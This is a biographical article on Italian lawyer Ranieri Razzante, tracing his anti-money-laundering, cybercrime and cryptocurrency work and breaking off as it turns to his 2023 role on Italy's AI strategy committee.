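# Ranieri Razzante: from anti-money-laundering law to Italian AI policy

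## Training, early career and the law of money laundering (1984–2001)

Ranieri Razzante, born in Taranto in 1965, is an Italian lawyer and university teacher who specialises in the law against money laundering. In 2023 the Italian government named him to the expert committee that wrote the national AI strategy for 2024–2026. He came to that work from financial crime, by way of computer crime and cryptocurrencies, subjects on which he had published since 2006 and 2014. (Ruben Razzante, a scholar of information law in Milan who also writes on AI, is a different person.)

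Nearly everything known about Razzante's early years comes from two CVs that he wrote himself. *Curriculum vitae/studiorum*, a seventeen-page list whose latest entry dates from November 2020, gives the fuller account. *Curriculum Vitae*, signed on 8 March 2025, covers this period more briefly. The two agree on most dates before 2001, but this is weak confirmation because he wrote both. Short author notes in two foreign-affairs magazines, Aspenia online's *Ranieri Razzante* and Longitude's *Ranieri Razzante*, cover only later posts.

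### Accountant first, lawyer later

Razzante trained in business before law. According to his 2020 CV, he earned a school diploma in accounting at Tursi, in the southern province of Matera, in 1983–84. He earned a degree in economics and commerce from La Sapienza University in Rome in 1990–91, with a thesis in commercial law. In 1992 he completed a postgraduate specialisation there in international tax law and qualified as an accountant at the University of Lecce. He was on the Rome register of accountants from 1994 to 2003.

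In December 1995 he moved to the Associazione Bancaria Italiana (ABI), the trade association of Italy's banks. He worked in its regulatory area until January 1999, first on banking and financial rules and then in legal affairs. In his 2020 CV Razzante says he was "in service" at the association, which suggests he was an employee, but in his 2025 CV he lists the role as consultant. From February 1999 to January 2001 he was a manager at a firm, which he does not name, that sold training and consulting to banks.

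The law degree came last, at La Sapienza in 2000–01, with a thesis in banking law. By then he had published a book on the subject that made his career, *La normativa antiriciclaggio in Italia* (Anti-money-laundering rules in Italy), which the Turin legal publisher Giappichelli brought out in March 1999. A commentary he edited with C. Di Noia on the "Draghi law", the 1998 reform of Italian financial markets, followed three months later. He also lists two courses he taught on anti-money-laundering rules, one for managers of the Italian post office in June 1997 and one for the savings banks' central institute in September 1998. Readers can check the books in a library catalogue, but Razzante himself is the only source for the courses and the two jobs.

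Razzante's 2020 CV says he had been on the register of the Rome bar since 5 March 2009, but his 2025 CV gives the year as 2005. The date matters legally because under *Legge 31 dicembre 2012, n. 247* (2012), the statute on the legal profession, only people who are or have been on a bar register may use the title *avvocato* (state attorneys apart). Both years are possible for someone who graduated in 2000–01. 2009 is only the better guess, because the earlier CV gives a day and month, and the later one is more compressed, so a slip there is easy to imagine. He may also have passed the bar examination in 2005 and registered in 2009, though neither CV contains anything to support that. The entry in the Rome bar's own register would settle the date, but neither CV reproduces it.

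### What the law is for

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money or goods so that someone can use them openly. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a flat with a suitcase of banknotes. But if the money first passes through a restaurant's till, then a company account, then a loan between two companies, it looks like business income when the dealer buys the flat.

Italy's criminal code punishes money laundering, while a separate body of law, the one Razzante works in, aims to prevent it. The preventive rules apply to people who have done nothing wrong but whose services launderers need. They must know their clients, keep records and report anything that looks suspicious. In *Decreto legislativo 21 novembre 2007, n. 231* (2007), Italy's main anti-money-laundering law (hereafter Decree 231/2007), "criminal activity" covers any non-negligent crime, so the money need not have any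 connection to the mafia.

Anti-money-laundering rules applied first to banks. In 1991 the European Community adopted its first directive on laundering, and Italy passed a law to limit cash and bearer securities and to keep launderers out of the financial system. A decree of May 1997 revised the reporting of suspicious transactions, and another of September 1999 extended the rules to trades outside finance that are useful to launderers, including estate agency. A second European directive extended them to the professions in 2001. Italy put that directive into law in 2004, giving notaries, accountants and lawyers the same kind of duties as banks.

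Razzante's early publications follow this sequence closely. Each extension of the rules created a new group of people who needed them explained. He published an essay on the 1997 decree in 1998, a comment on the 1999 extension in autumn 1999, and an essay on the position of non-financial firms in 2000. In 2004 he wrote about the new duties of the professions and addressed the national bar council about them.

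Anti-money-laundering duties were harder to apply to the professions than to the banks. A lawyer owes a client secrecy, which conflicts with a duty to report that client to the state. The law therefore gives lawyers a partial exemption. They have the duties when they help with matters such as property sales, company formation or the handling of money, but they need not report what they learn while defending a client or advising on litigation. The professional bodies settle much of the detail in technical rules for their members, after an opinion from the Financial Security Committee at the economy ministry. When the banking union Fisac CGIL described the process in *Antiriciclaggio i compiti degli ordini professionali*, the accountants and notaries had their clearance and the lawyers were still waiting. For a small practice the burden is practical. Commissione Antiriciclaggio's *Gli adempimenti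 antiriciclaggio per gli avvocati* (2016) came with a template for a paper register, a notice to hand to clients and a form for scoring risk.

### How Decree 231/2007 works

The decree, which put the third European directive of 2005 into Italian law, took effect on 29 December 2007. That year Razzante also sat on a ministry commission drafting a consolidated anti-money-laundering text. FIMAA Milano's *Antiriciclaggio*, a notice from the Milan estate agents' association, records that the decree's arrival also brought the end of the old foreign-exchange office and the creation of a Financial Intelligence Unit (UIF) inside the Bank of Italy. The sequence of duties is still recognisable, although a further decree in 2017 "substantially rewrites" the law, in the words of the Camera dei deputati's *Prevenzione dell'uso del riciclaggio dei proventi di attività*, a file of the lower house of Parliament.

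A bank opening an account, or a notary taking on a sale, must first record the client's name, date and place of birth, residence and tax code and check them against a document. The same duty applies to one-off transactions of 15,000 euros or more, and to suspicious transactions of any size. If the client is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, usually through a stake above 25 per cent.

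How closely a bank or professional must check a client depends on the risk. *Criteri e metodologie*, from the national bar council (CNF), treats this as the principle behind the whole system. Lawyers scale the check to the client and the kind of work. A pensioner opening a savings account gets a light check, while a politically exposed person gets a heavy one. This category includes ministers, members of parliament, senior judges and the mayors of towns with at least 15,000 inhabitants, along with their close relatives and known associates, and it applies until a year after the official leaves office. The bank or professional must also assess the exposure of the business as a whole, since a currency exchange near a border has different clients from a village branch.

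Anyone who cannot complete the checks must refuse the business. Lawyers call this abstention, and the UIF's handbook, *Normativa antiriciclaggio* (2023), lists it in its contents between client checks and record keeping. If the business goes ahead, the documents stay on file for ten years after the relationship ends so that an investigator can work out who paid whom.

The suspicious transaction report, a confidential message to the UIF, comes last. A bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect laundering; it needs no proof and does not have to name the underlying crime. If it can, it should report before carrying out the transaction, and it must not tell the client. The UIF analyses the report and passes it to the financial police and the anti-mafia investigators, who decide whether there is a case.

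This last step is the system's weak point because it depends on judgement. Two careful clerks can disagree about the same transfer, and the heavy penalties for failing to report encourage them to report too much. Razzante saw the problem early. In 2003 he published a note on a court ruling under a title that translates roughly as "the unbearable subjectivity of assessing suspicious transactions".

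In a bank, the clerk shares the judgement with designated officers. The Bank of Italy set out this internal organisation in an order of 10 March 2011, which the university text *Anti money laundering* lists among the measures implementing the decree. The anti-money-laundering officer keeps procedures in line with the law, tests whether they work, trains staff and reports to the board. A delegate for suspicious transactions, who may be the same person, receives internal alerts, assesses them and decides which to send to the UIF. Tosello (2012), in *L'evoluzione dell'obbligo segnaletico di collaborazione attiva in ambito antiriciclaggio*, argued that the reporting duty rests on client checks, because without their data nobody can evaluate a transaction or later justify the decision. The anti-money-laundering officers and delegates are the members of AIRA, the association that Razzante chairs.

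### A cash payment in three parts

Since 1 January 2023, the limit on cash payments between individuals has been 4,999.99 euros, according to Ecoblog's *Contanti, stretta sui pagamenti*. A senator from the governing party Fratelli d'Italia proposed raising the limit to 10,000 euros, with a flat tax of 500 euros on the larger payments, but Ecoblog's *Donazioni di denaro nel 2026* still gives the limit as 5,000 euros.

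*Decreto legislativo 21 novembre 2007, n. 231* defines a "split transaction" as a single operation in economic terms, at or above a legal limit, that someone carries out through several smaller ones within seven days. For example, a builder might pay a supplier's 12,000-euro invoice in cash, with 4,000 euros on Monday, 4,000 on Wednesday and 4,000 on Friday. Each payment is under the limit, but the law treats the three as one illegal payment. Spreading them over a month would not necessarily make them legal, because a transaction also counts as split if other facts point that way, such as a single invoice for a single delivery.

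He could lawfully have paid up to 4,999.99 euros in cash and sent the rest by bank transfer, or agreed genuine instalments at least seven days apart, as Popcorn TV's *Banca, rischi tra i 1.000 e i 50.000 euro di multa* sets out. He risks a fine of between 1,000 and 50,000 euros.

Now suppose the supplier's accountant enters the three receipts in the books. The accountant must notify the economy ministry of the breach of the cash limit within thirty days, and must also judge whether to send the UIF a suspicious transaction report. The builder's own customers may have paid him in cash, or he may be dodging tax or spending someone else's drug money. The supplier's bank faces the same question when the supplier deposits the 12,000 euros. The bank may take the money because the cash limit does not apply to deposits and withdrawals, as the business association Unimpresa noted in a guide that appeared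 in La Nuova Padania's *Scandalo Perugia* (2024). It still has to consider whether a deposit of that size fits what it knows of the client.

### The other Decree 231

Italian lawyers call two different laws "the 231", and Razzante works with both. Decree 231/2001 makes a company liable for certain crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest. The company can defend itself by showing that it had adopted a serious compliance programme and appointed an independent body to supervise it. Decree 231/2007, the anti-money-laundering law described above, added laundering to the crimes for which a company can be liable under the 2001 decree. A bank whose managers knowingly launder a client's money in the bank's interest can therefore face proceedings for the crime under the 2001 decree and for the checks it failed to make under the 2007 decree.

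### The rules in 2026

The European Union rewrote its money-laundering rules in 2024 and created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). Italy is adopting the new directive in parts, with one decree of 31 December 2025, listed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2026), and a second of June 2026, *Decreto legislativo 10 giugno 2026, n. 122* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026). The second amends Decree 231/2007 to give direct access to the register of beneficial owners to AMLA, for joint analyses, and to a list of Italian and European authorities. Banks and professionals who consult the register must keep proof of the entry and still assess the risk themselves.

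## Teaching, professional bodies and advice to the state (2002–2023)

From 2002 Razzante taught anti-money-laundering rules at a series of universities and police schools. He also founded a company that sells advice on them, leads the association of the officers who apply them, and has advised ministries and Parliament. His own CVs are again the main evidence for these posts, and the only evidence for many of them.

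### A professor on contract

Aspenia online introduces Razzante as "Professor" of two subjects at the University of Bologna. His CVs give the exact title, *professore a contratto*, or contract professor. In Italy this is an outside expert whom a university hires to teach a course, usually for a year at a time, without a permanent chair. Many contract professors have their main job elsewhere, as Razzante does. The title shows that a university wanted his knowledge of the field, but does not imply a career in academic research.

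Razzante began as a *cultore della materia*, a subject assistant who helps a professor with examinations and seminars, a role he held at La Sapienza and at universities in Latina and Naples between 1993 and 2004. His first teaching contracts date from 2002–03. One, in comparative private law at Castellanza, near Milan, lasted a year. The other, at the economics faculty in Macerata, ran for six academic years, until 2007–08, and covered anti-money-laundering legislation and insurance law. In 2006–07 he also coordinated a master's course there on the economics and law of anti-money-laundering.

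He then taught anti-money-laundering legislation at the Mediterranea University of Reggio Calabria in 2008–09 and 2009–10. He also taught the economics of financial intermediaries at Florence during those two years and for one more.

Razzante's longest-running teaching post is at the University of Bologna's Forlì campus, where he has taught financial intermediation and anti-money-laundering legislation since 2011–12. His 2025 CV still lists the course as current. In 2019–20 he added a second course at Forlì, on the sociology and politics of illegal markets. He also taught international anti-money-laundering rules at Guglielmo Marconi, an online university in Rome, from 2012–13 to 2018–19. The evidence is strongest for Bologna because the university has published his 2020 CV on its website. An author note in Longitude also lists him at Bologna and Marconi, but contributors usually supply such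 notes themselves.

### Courses for police, magistrates and intelligence staff

Razzante describes himself as the professor in charge (*professore titolare*) of the course in economics and anti-money-laundering legislation at the tax police school of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. The school trains officers, so this is not a university chair.

His first listed police course was in June and July 2003, when he taught officers from southern Italy on an EU-funded programme. His busiest year of teaching was 2008, just after Decree 231/2007 took effect. In June he explained client checks and record keeping to the Guardia di Finanza's tax police unit in Rome, and in October he lectured to magistrates in Teramo on using the new rules against illicit wealth. He also taught the new law to managers of the bank Cariparma between July and December, and to post office staff in October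 and November.

He also taught at the Department of Information for Security, the part of the Prime Minister's office that coordinates Italy's two intelligence agencies. The course from March to May 2009 covered money laundering and terrorist financing, and the course a year later covered economic and financial regulation. Razzante's 2020 CV lists further courses there in 2015, 2016 and 2017.

Intelligence staff need a specialist in money laundering because the preventive rules also cover the financing of terrorism. Unlike laundered money, the money for an attack often has a legal source, which may be a salary or a charitable gift, but banks look for both with the same client checks and reports. In July 2015 Razzante gave a session on the financing of terrorism to the national anti-mafia prosecutor and the prosecutor's deputies, whose office had taken on terrorism earlier that year.

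His other police teaching is harder to measure. He lists the Carabinieri officers' school, the Carabinieri institute of investigative techniques, the State Police college and the joint college where senior officers of the different forces train together. An entry such as "teacher at" could mean a full course or one morning. The dates he gives are often for a single session, such as a lecture on "ethnic mafias" for the Carabinieri institute on 29 September 2020 or one on the financing of terrorism at the joint college on 3 February that year. He returned to some of these schools over several years, so they evidently wanted him back, but he probably taught fewer hours than the long list suggests.

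### AIRA, CRST and IUS Consulting

AIRA dates from 2008, the first year in which banks had to apply Decree 231/2007. It is a non-profit association for people who work on anti-money-laundering in finance and insurance. According to IUS Consulting's course brochure *AML&CYBER Certificate® 3* (2025), AIRA aims to make the profession easier to practise, improve its members' qualifications and win recognition for their role. It also represents them before Italian, European and international bodies. The role did not yet have that recognition in 2008, since the Bank of Italy order defining the anti-money-laundering officer's tasks came in 2011.

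In his 2025 CV, Razzante describes AIRA more modestly, as a cultural association that promotes and spreads knowledge of the anti-money-laundering rules. Both descriptions can be true, but they give different impressions of what its president does. A cultural association teaches and publishes, but one that also takes its members' requests to public institutions represents their interests, in this case those of the staff who carry out the rules inside regulated firms.

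CRST is AIRA's research centre, based at AIRA in Rome. Razzante directs it, and it covers money laundering, terrorist financing and cybersecurity. Neither CV gives its staff numbers or budget. According to Longitude, Razzante also directed a separate observatory on money laundering and terrorist financing at LUISS, a private university in Rome.

Razzante created IUS Consulting, the commercial part of the group, and is its president. The company advises businesses, banks, financial firms and insurers on their internal organisation, and also offers training, research and publishing. Its legal review, which Razzante edits, has readers beyond its clients. The banking union Fisac CGIL, for example, adapted an article from it by Arianna Marchi to explain the anti-money-laundering officer's role.

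AIRA awards the professional certificate after an examination, and IUS Consulting, which the brochure calls AIRA's "Preferred Partner", runs the preparatory course. A bank's compliance officer seeking the 2025 certificate would write to IUS Consulting for the fee and enrolment details, attend 13.5 hours of online classes over three days on crypto-assets, European financial rules and cybersecurity, and then take AIRA's examination. People who already held either of AIRA's two earlier certificates could take the same course to keep them valid. The certificate attests to knowledge and technical skill, and the brochure mentions no law that requires compliance officers to hold one.

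AIRA and the company are separate entities, and AIRA "operates autonomously", according to the brochure. But Razzante is president of both, and his 2025 CV lists the same office for them.

Razzante advises firms that must follow anti-money-laundering rules and trains their staff, and he has also advised public bodies on the rules themselves. By November 2020 he listed insurers, banks, gambling operators, professional orders and public prosecutors' offices among his clients. He had also advised the estate agents' federation FIAIP and the anti-money-laundering commission of the national council of notaries. According to a University of Florence notice, he chaired a series of four events under the name of Cerved, a business-information company, on topics ranging from new regulations to "innovative solutions" for checking clients.

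Razzante has also served on the supervisory bodies that companies appoint under Decree 231/2001, the company-liability law. By 2020 he had chaired the one at the Italian payments arm of MoneyGram, the money-transfer company. That year he was chairing the one at Agecontrol, a company controlled by the agriculture ministry, and was vice-chair at SKS365 Malta, an online gambling firm.

### Drafting rules at the Economy Ministry

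Razzante's first advisory post with a firm date was on the Economy Ministry's 2007 commission to draft a consolidated anti-money-laundering text. Such a text, or *testo unico*, would gather into one law the Italian rules that were by then spread over several.

Razzante's two CVs are the only evidence that he was a member of the commission, and they do not include what became of the draft. The commission may have helped to prepare Decree 231/2007, which Italy adopted in November 2007 and which did much of the same work, but the only reason to think so is that both date from the same year.

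He also belonged to the ministry's anti-money-laundering committee and to its working group on payment-card fraud, where he coordinated the analysis of legislation. He gives no dates for either.

### The Parliamentary Anti-Mafia Commission

The Parliamentary Anti-Mafia Commission is a committee of inquiry made up of deputies and senators. Parliament created the first one in 1962 to investigate the mafia in Sicily, and every parliament from the early 1980s to 2018 had one. Under the constitution, a commission of inquiry has the same investigative powers and limits as the judicial authorities. It can order searches and hear witnesses, who face criminal penalties for lying. Commissione parlamentare antimafia's *Attività svolta* (2017), a report on the commission's work since 2013, describes a search and seizure it ordered during an inquiry into the mafia and freemasonry, after the people concerned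 had repeatedly refused to cooperate.

Much of the commission's work is close to Razzante's field. Its mandate includes checking whether the law does enough to prevent money laundering, with particular attention to financial intermediaries and networks of companies, and it can propose changes to Parliament.

Razzante says he was first appointed a consultant to the Commissione parlamentare antimafia on 23 March 2010, when Senator Giuseppe Pisanu chaired it. One of the commission's twelve internal committees dealt with laundering and financial countermeasures. The commission approved reports on laundering through gambling and on the national archive of financial accounts. Its *Relazione conclusiva* (2013) explains that the parliament ended too early for a full final report, so the members attached papers by their consultants instead. These papers give some idea of what a consultant did, though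 neither CV identifies a paper or proposal that Razzante wrote for the commission.

His second appointment began on 7 March 2014, under the next chair, Rosy Bindi. By December 2017 the commission had held 240 sessions, compared with a previous maximum of 112 by its own count, and had made 105 visits in Italy and abroad.

In February 2015 the leadership of the Commissione parlamentare antimafia renewed all existing collaborations for the year and added five part-time collaborators, three of them Carabinieri officers. The five worked without pay and attended only when summoned, according to the commission's bulletin, *Audizione del capo del Dipartimento dell'Amministrazione penitenziaria, Santi Consolo* (2015). The renewal covered Razzante if he was already a consultant, but the bulletin names only the five newcomers, and his terms may have been different.

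In his 2020 CV, Razzante writes that his 2010 appointment lasted until "the end of the 2018 legislature". A single appointment could not have lasted that long, because the parliament sitting in 2010 ended in 2013 and the next commission did not elect its chair until October of that year. His 2025 CV repeats the entry without the year. Most likely he served two separate periods, 2010 to 2013 and 2014 to 2018, and the 2020 CV gives the end year of the second for the first. Longitude also calls him an adviser to the commission, but the exact dates come only from Razzante.

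### Credit brokers, gambling licences and the development ministry

From September 2011 to the end of 2012, Razzante was a member of the body that keeps the register of credit brokers and financial agents. A credit broker puts a borrower in touch with lenders, while a financial agent sells loans for a particular lender. Both must be on the register to work, and both have anti-money-laundering duties. This appointment is the easiest to check because Razzante gives the date of the Economy Ministry decree that made it, 15 September 2011.

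In 2012 he also sat on two selection committees for the state monopolies agency, which then regulated gambling. One dealt with the licence to build and run the computer network that links gaming machines, and the other with licences for lotteries and betting. In 2015 he joined an advisory committee on gambling addiction at the agency that had absorbed the monopolies agency.

Razzante advised the Ministry of Economic Development on legislation about insurance, competition, businesses and consumers, but his CVs give different dates for the work. The 2020 CV dates it to 2012, and the 2025 CV to July 2013 through February 2014. The later dates look more reliable because they are precise to the month and fall within the term of Enrico Letta's government, which left office in February 2014. Advisers often leave with their ministers. He could also have worked for the ministry twice, but neither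 CV lists two appointments.

### The commissioner against extortion and usury

By his own account, Razzante had also advised the government's commissioner against extortion and usury since 15 July 2015. The commissioner coordinates state help for victims of protection rackets and illegal lending, and chairs the committee that decides on payments from a solidarity fund. The office belongs to the Interior Ministry and its holder is usually a prefect, so Razzante calls his post adviser to the "anti-racket prefect".

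The work overlaps with anti-money-laundering. A loan shark has to hide the origin of the interest, and may take over a debtor's shop or restaurant and use it to launder other money. A bank may notice signs of usury before the police do, such as when a shopkeeper starts withdrawing cash every week with no business reason. The bank's report to the UIF can then lead investigators to the lender.

Aspenia online also names him as adviser to the commissioner. Razzante still listed the post as current in November 2020, but he describes both it and his work for the Anti-Mafia Commission as past in the summary at the top of his 2025 CV.

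## Writing on financial crime, computer crime and cryptocurrency (2002–2022)

Razzante's early books are about banks. He then wrote about accountants, gold shops and computer criminals, and by 2014 he was writing about Bitcoin. The titles, dates and co-authors come from his two CVs, which separate the books he wrote alone from those he co-wrote or edited.

### Manuals for people who apply the rules

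In 2002 Razzante and F. Toscano published a book on bank secrecy in tax and anti-money-laundering investigations. Bank secrecy is a bank's duty to keep its clients' affairs confidential, which obstructs tax inspectors checking for undeclared income and investigators tracing the proceeds of crime. Italy had cut it back for both purposes since 1991, so a bank's legal office had to know which officials could request which records. Razzante had already commented on the national register of bank accounts in 2000, and in 2014 he wrote a book on the tax register and anti-money-laundering checks.

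Razzante published his main manual, *La regolamentazione antiriciclaggio in Italia* (Anti-money-laundering regulation in Italy), in 2006, with a preface by Pier Luigi Vigna, a former national anti-mafia prosecutor. Decree 231/2007 then replaced much of the law it explained, so much of the book was out of date by January 2008. Razzante published a commentary on the new rules that year and a new edition of the manual in 2011. Italian legal commentaries usually explain a statute article by article. Lawyers and compliance officers consult them for specific cases, and few read them through.

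*Il riciclaggio nella giurisprudenza* (Money laundering in case law), which Razzante also wrote alone in 2011, deals with court rulings. These matter because the criminal code defines laundering in a few lines and leaves hard cases, such as tax evasion, to judges. Since a tax evader keeps his own money rather than taking someone else's, a defence lawyer can argue that there are no criminal proceeds to launder. Razzante evidently disagreed. The title of his 2015 note on a ruling by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, describes the relationship between the two crimes as "unequivocal".

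Until January 2015, Italian law did not separately punish criminals for laundering the proceeds of their own crimes. Razzante also wrote about the new offence of self-laundering as it was introduced, and about its effect on companies' compliance programmes. In a 2016 note on another Cassation ruling, he discussed the offence's main limit, which is that a criminal law cannot apply to acts committed before it existed.

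Razzante lists six books for 2013, including a collection of the legal texts, a guide for the professions and a volume on the limits on cash. That is too many in one year for them all to be research monographs. They are practical reference books that readers must replace whenever the law changes, and their number is better evidence of demand for his explanations than of original scholarship.

### From the digital signature to computer crime

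Razzante's work first dealt with technology as a problem of identifying clients. The anti-money-laundering rules were designed for a clerk who saw the client and an identity card at a counter, but clients could now open accounts by telephone or online. Razzante wrote about distance contracts in 2000 and about the digital signature in 2001. A digital signature uses a secret key to link an electronic document to a certified holder. It shows that someone used the key, but the bank still has to trust that it was the holder. Twenty years later he was still writing about the subject, with an article on notaries, anti-money-laundering rules and computer aids.

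His first book on digital matters, *La disciplina dei reati informatici* (The law of computer crime), appeared in 2006. He wrote it with L. Cuomo, whom Razzante identifies as a magistrate at the prosecutor's office in Isernia, in southern Italy. In March 2008, Italy passed a law ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, and in 2009 the two published a book on the "new" law of computer crime. The 2008 law changed several offences, set rules for collecting digital evidence and added computer crimes, such as breaking into a competitor's server, to Decree 231/2001, the company-liability law. This gave a compliance specialist a practical reason to study hacking, though Cuomo co-wrote both books and presumably contributed much of the criminal procedure.

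Razzante's 2012 essay on phishing examines how the Court of Cassation treats people recruited to transfer the stolen money. In a typical case, a fraudster tricks a bank customer into typing her password on a false website and moves 3,000 euros from her account to someone he has recruited by email as a "financial manager". The recruit keeps a few hundred euros and wires the rest abroad. The police can find him easily because his name is on the transfer, but he may say that he thought the job was real. Whether he is guilty of laundering depends on what he knew or suspected about the money.

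### Bitcoin and the missing intermediary

Before he wrote about Bitcoin, Razzante wrote about other ways money moved outside banks. He published an essay on laundering through gold in 2012 and a book on cash-for-gold shops in 2013. In 2014 he published an essay on shadow banking, which is lending by firms that are not banks, in *Gnosis*, the review of Italy's domestic intelligence agency. His nine-page essay "Bitcoin and digital currencies: legal problems" (translated title) appeared in the next issue, number 4 of 2014. He wrote eleven pieces for *Gnosis* between 2008 and 2018.

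Bitcoin has no issuer and needs no bank. Its users share a ledger, the blockchain, which records every payment from one address to another. Anyone can read the ledger, but the addresses have no names attached. *Bitcoin e antiriciclaggio*, a 2016 essay by Nina Passarelli on the Italian intelligence services' website, Sicurezza Nazionale, describes the result as "digital cash".

Suppose a dealer sells drugs online for bitcoin. He sends the coins to a mixing service, which pools them with other people's and pays out the same value from different addresses. He then sells the coins he receives for euros on an exchange. When the euros reach his bank, he can explain them as a trading profit. The bank may be suspicious, but no one involved in the earlier steps had a duty to ask his name.

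Soana (2022), in *Obblighi di prevenzione del riciclaggio e cripto-attività*, explains that anti-money-laundering law works by regulating intermediaries, so a technology that lets people pay each other without one undermines that strategy. In practice, most users did go through a firm, because they wanted to buy coins with euros or have someone else hold their coins. But as the banking union Fisac CGIL noted in a study, exchanges and digital wallet providers had no duty to check clients, identify beneficial owners or report suspicions.

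Virtual currency was also hard to define in law. Russo (2021), in *Analisi civilistica delle monete virtuali*, treats its legal classification as a complex question that affects contracts and tax. The classification matters less for the crime of laundering, because the criminal code covers money, goods and "other benefits". A prosecutor can therefore charge someone who launders bitcoin whether or not bitcoin counts as money. The preventive duties were harder to apply because they attach to particular kinds of firm, and in 2014 the law did not name crypto exchanges among them.

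Razzante clearly saw Bitcoin as a legal problem, and his later titles suggest he also saw it as a danger. The titles do not show which remedy he preferred, and he should not get credit for the one legislators chose.

### Terrorism and new technology

Terrorism had become a second subject for Razzante by 2016, when he and R. Mugavero published *Terrorismo e nuove tecnologie* (Terrorism and new technologies). He had written a book on terrorist financing in 2011, and after the attacks in Europe he wrote about terrorism almost every year until 2020.

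New payment methods matter in terrorist financing for a different reason than in laundering. A launderer usually has a large sum to explain, while someone planning an attack may need only enough for a van and a few weeks' rent, which is too little to stand out in a bank's records. An organisation can also publish a cryptocurrency address and collect donations from strangers in several countries. FIRSTonline reported that the Department of Information for Security, where Razzante had taught, warned in its annual report to Parliament covering 2017 that cryptocurrencies could be used for money laundering, terrorist financing, tax evasion and the illegal export of capital. The Department also noted that a growing number of companies, especially in finance, had begun blockchain projects to cut costs.

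A bank that must report terrorist financing needs to know what counts as terrorism, but states have never agreed on a general definition. Razzante wrote more than sixty pages on this question in the joint police college's journal in 2018, calling it an old and unresolved international problem. The lack of agreement matters in practice when one country lists a group as terrorist and another does not, because a donation to that group may be lawful where the donor sends it.

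In July 2021 Razzante started an online journal on intelligence and security with the legal publisher Filodiritto. In the opening editorial, he linked the journal to CRST, the research centre he directs, and invited unpaid contributions from qualified readers (Razzante, 2021). The first issue ranged well beyond technology, with articles on Italy's migration agreements with Libya, on Mozambique, and on piracy and international laundering (Filodiritto, 2021).

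### The cryptocurrency writings of 2018 and 2019

Razzante returned to cryptocurrency in 2018, after the price of bitcoin had risen steeply and crashed. He edited *Bitcoin e criptovalute* (Bitcoin and cryptocurrencies), a volume on their tax, legal and financial aspects. Russo cites its chapter by Leone and Parisella. The same year, Razzante wrote articles for a notaries' journal and for the Carabinieri's review, the second on security risks.

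He also spoke about the subject to professionals who would encounter it at work. In November 2018 he spoke to compliance staff at Crédit Agricole Cariparma in Milan, and in December he addressed a notaries' conference on blockchain "between opportunities and fears". If a buyer offers bitcoin for a flat, the notary must assess where the coins came from, but the ledger shows the transfers without identifying the people involved.

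In January 2019 he published a case note on cryptocurrency as a contribution to a company's assets. Company law is strict about such contributions because creditors rely on them. Unlike cash, a little-traded token may have no reliable price, and an expert's valuation can be out of date within a week.

His article in the December 2019 issue of the Italian monthly *Formiche* was for general readers. Its title, which means "The pitfalls of blockchain and bitcoin", extends the warning from the currency to its underlying technology. The two carry different risks. For example, launderers gain nothing when a bank uses a blockchain to settle payments among participants whose names are all on record.

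### What the law did

By the time of the *Formiche* article, Italy had closed part of the gap. The 2017 decree that rewrote Decree 231/2007 extended anti-money-laundering rules to firms that exchange virtual currency for official money. Accinni (2020), in *Cybersecurity e criptovalute*, presents Italy as a European front-runner in this, since the EU's fifth anti-money-laundering directive followed only in May 2018. A decree of October 2019 added wallet providers. Croce (2021), in *Cyberlaundering e valute virtuali*, treats these two decrees as the start and end of the preventive reform.

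The solution was to find the firms that remained in the system and treat them like banks. The dealer in the example above would have to show the exchange his identity document before selling his coins, and the exchange would have to report him if the sale looked suspicious. Crypto firms also had to join a special section of the money-changers' register, as Fisac CGIL explained. That section opened in 2022 and is run by the body that registers credit brokers. Razzante had sat on that body ten years earlier.

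Ignoring these duties does not automatically make an exchange a launderer. Bocconi's *Non tutto è riciclaggio* points out that a prosecutor would have to prove that the exchange intended to take part in the crime. A careless firm therefore risks penalties for the checks it missed, but the criminal charge requires that it knew what it was helping to hide.

In *Money laundering, Stablecoin overtaking Bitcoin to avoid reports*, Cimmarusti describes a new article of Decree 231/2007 that requires foreign firms to name a contact point in Italy. The rule targets firms that operate through websites or independent cash machines. Many of these operators had been outside Italian supervision. Even so, a growing share of the flows escapes the controls.

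Stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an official currency such as the dollar, weaken its central remedy. They appear increasingly often in suspicious transaction reports, according to Fisac CGIL's summary of a 2025 UIF newsletter. Bitcoin's price swings gave criminals a reason to change it into euros, at which point an exchange could check them. A stablecoin holds its value, so they can keep it and spend it without converting it. Soana's objection then applies in full, because a payment between two private wallets may involve no firm that could report it.

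### Courses in innovation law and security

Razzante's teaching moved in the same direction, though less far. In 2019–20, the academic year of the *Formiche* article, he became contract professor of innovation law at the Frosinone campus of the University of Cassino and Southern Lazio. The post may not have lasted, since his 2025 CV lists his subject at Cassino as economic law and no longer mentions innovation. The university may have renamed the course or given him another.

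Razzante has worked on digital security mostly through master's programmes run by others. In 2016–17 he taught on a master's in electronic systems for security, defence and intelligence at Rome's Tor Vergata University. He also lists himself as scientific adviser to a master's in economic intelligence and cybersecurity at the Mediterranea University of Reggio Calabria, and as a member of the editorial committee of a journal on internet law. He contributes legal expertise to such programmes. On the standard European CV form, he rates his own digital skills as "intermediate" in all five categories, from handling information to solving technical problems.

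## Artificial intelligence policy: the national committee, Parliament and a book on crime (2023–2026)

By autumn 2023 Razzante was teaching a course on the techniques and rules of cybersecurity at Suor Orsola Benincasa University in Naples. When the Italian government presented its new AI committee that November, it introduced him as a teacher of this course and of money-laundering risk at Bologna. It mentioned no work on AI, and none of the books listed in his CVs is about AI.

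### The committee of 2023

Italy already had a strategic AI programme for 2022–2024, but three ministries had written it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. On 6 July 2023 the interministerial committee for the digital transition decided to revise it. A decree of 13 October created a committee of experts to support Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation at the Prime Minister's office. The experts had to assess the impact of AI and prepare a national AI plan, with Italy's G7 presidency approaching.

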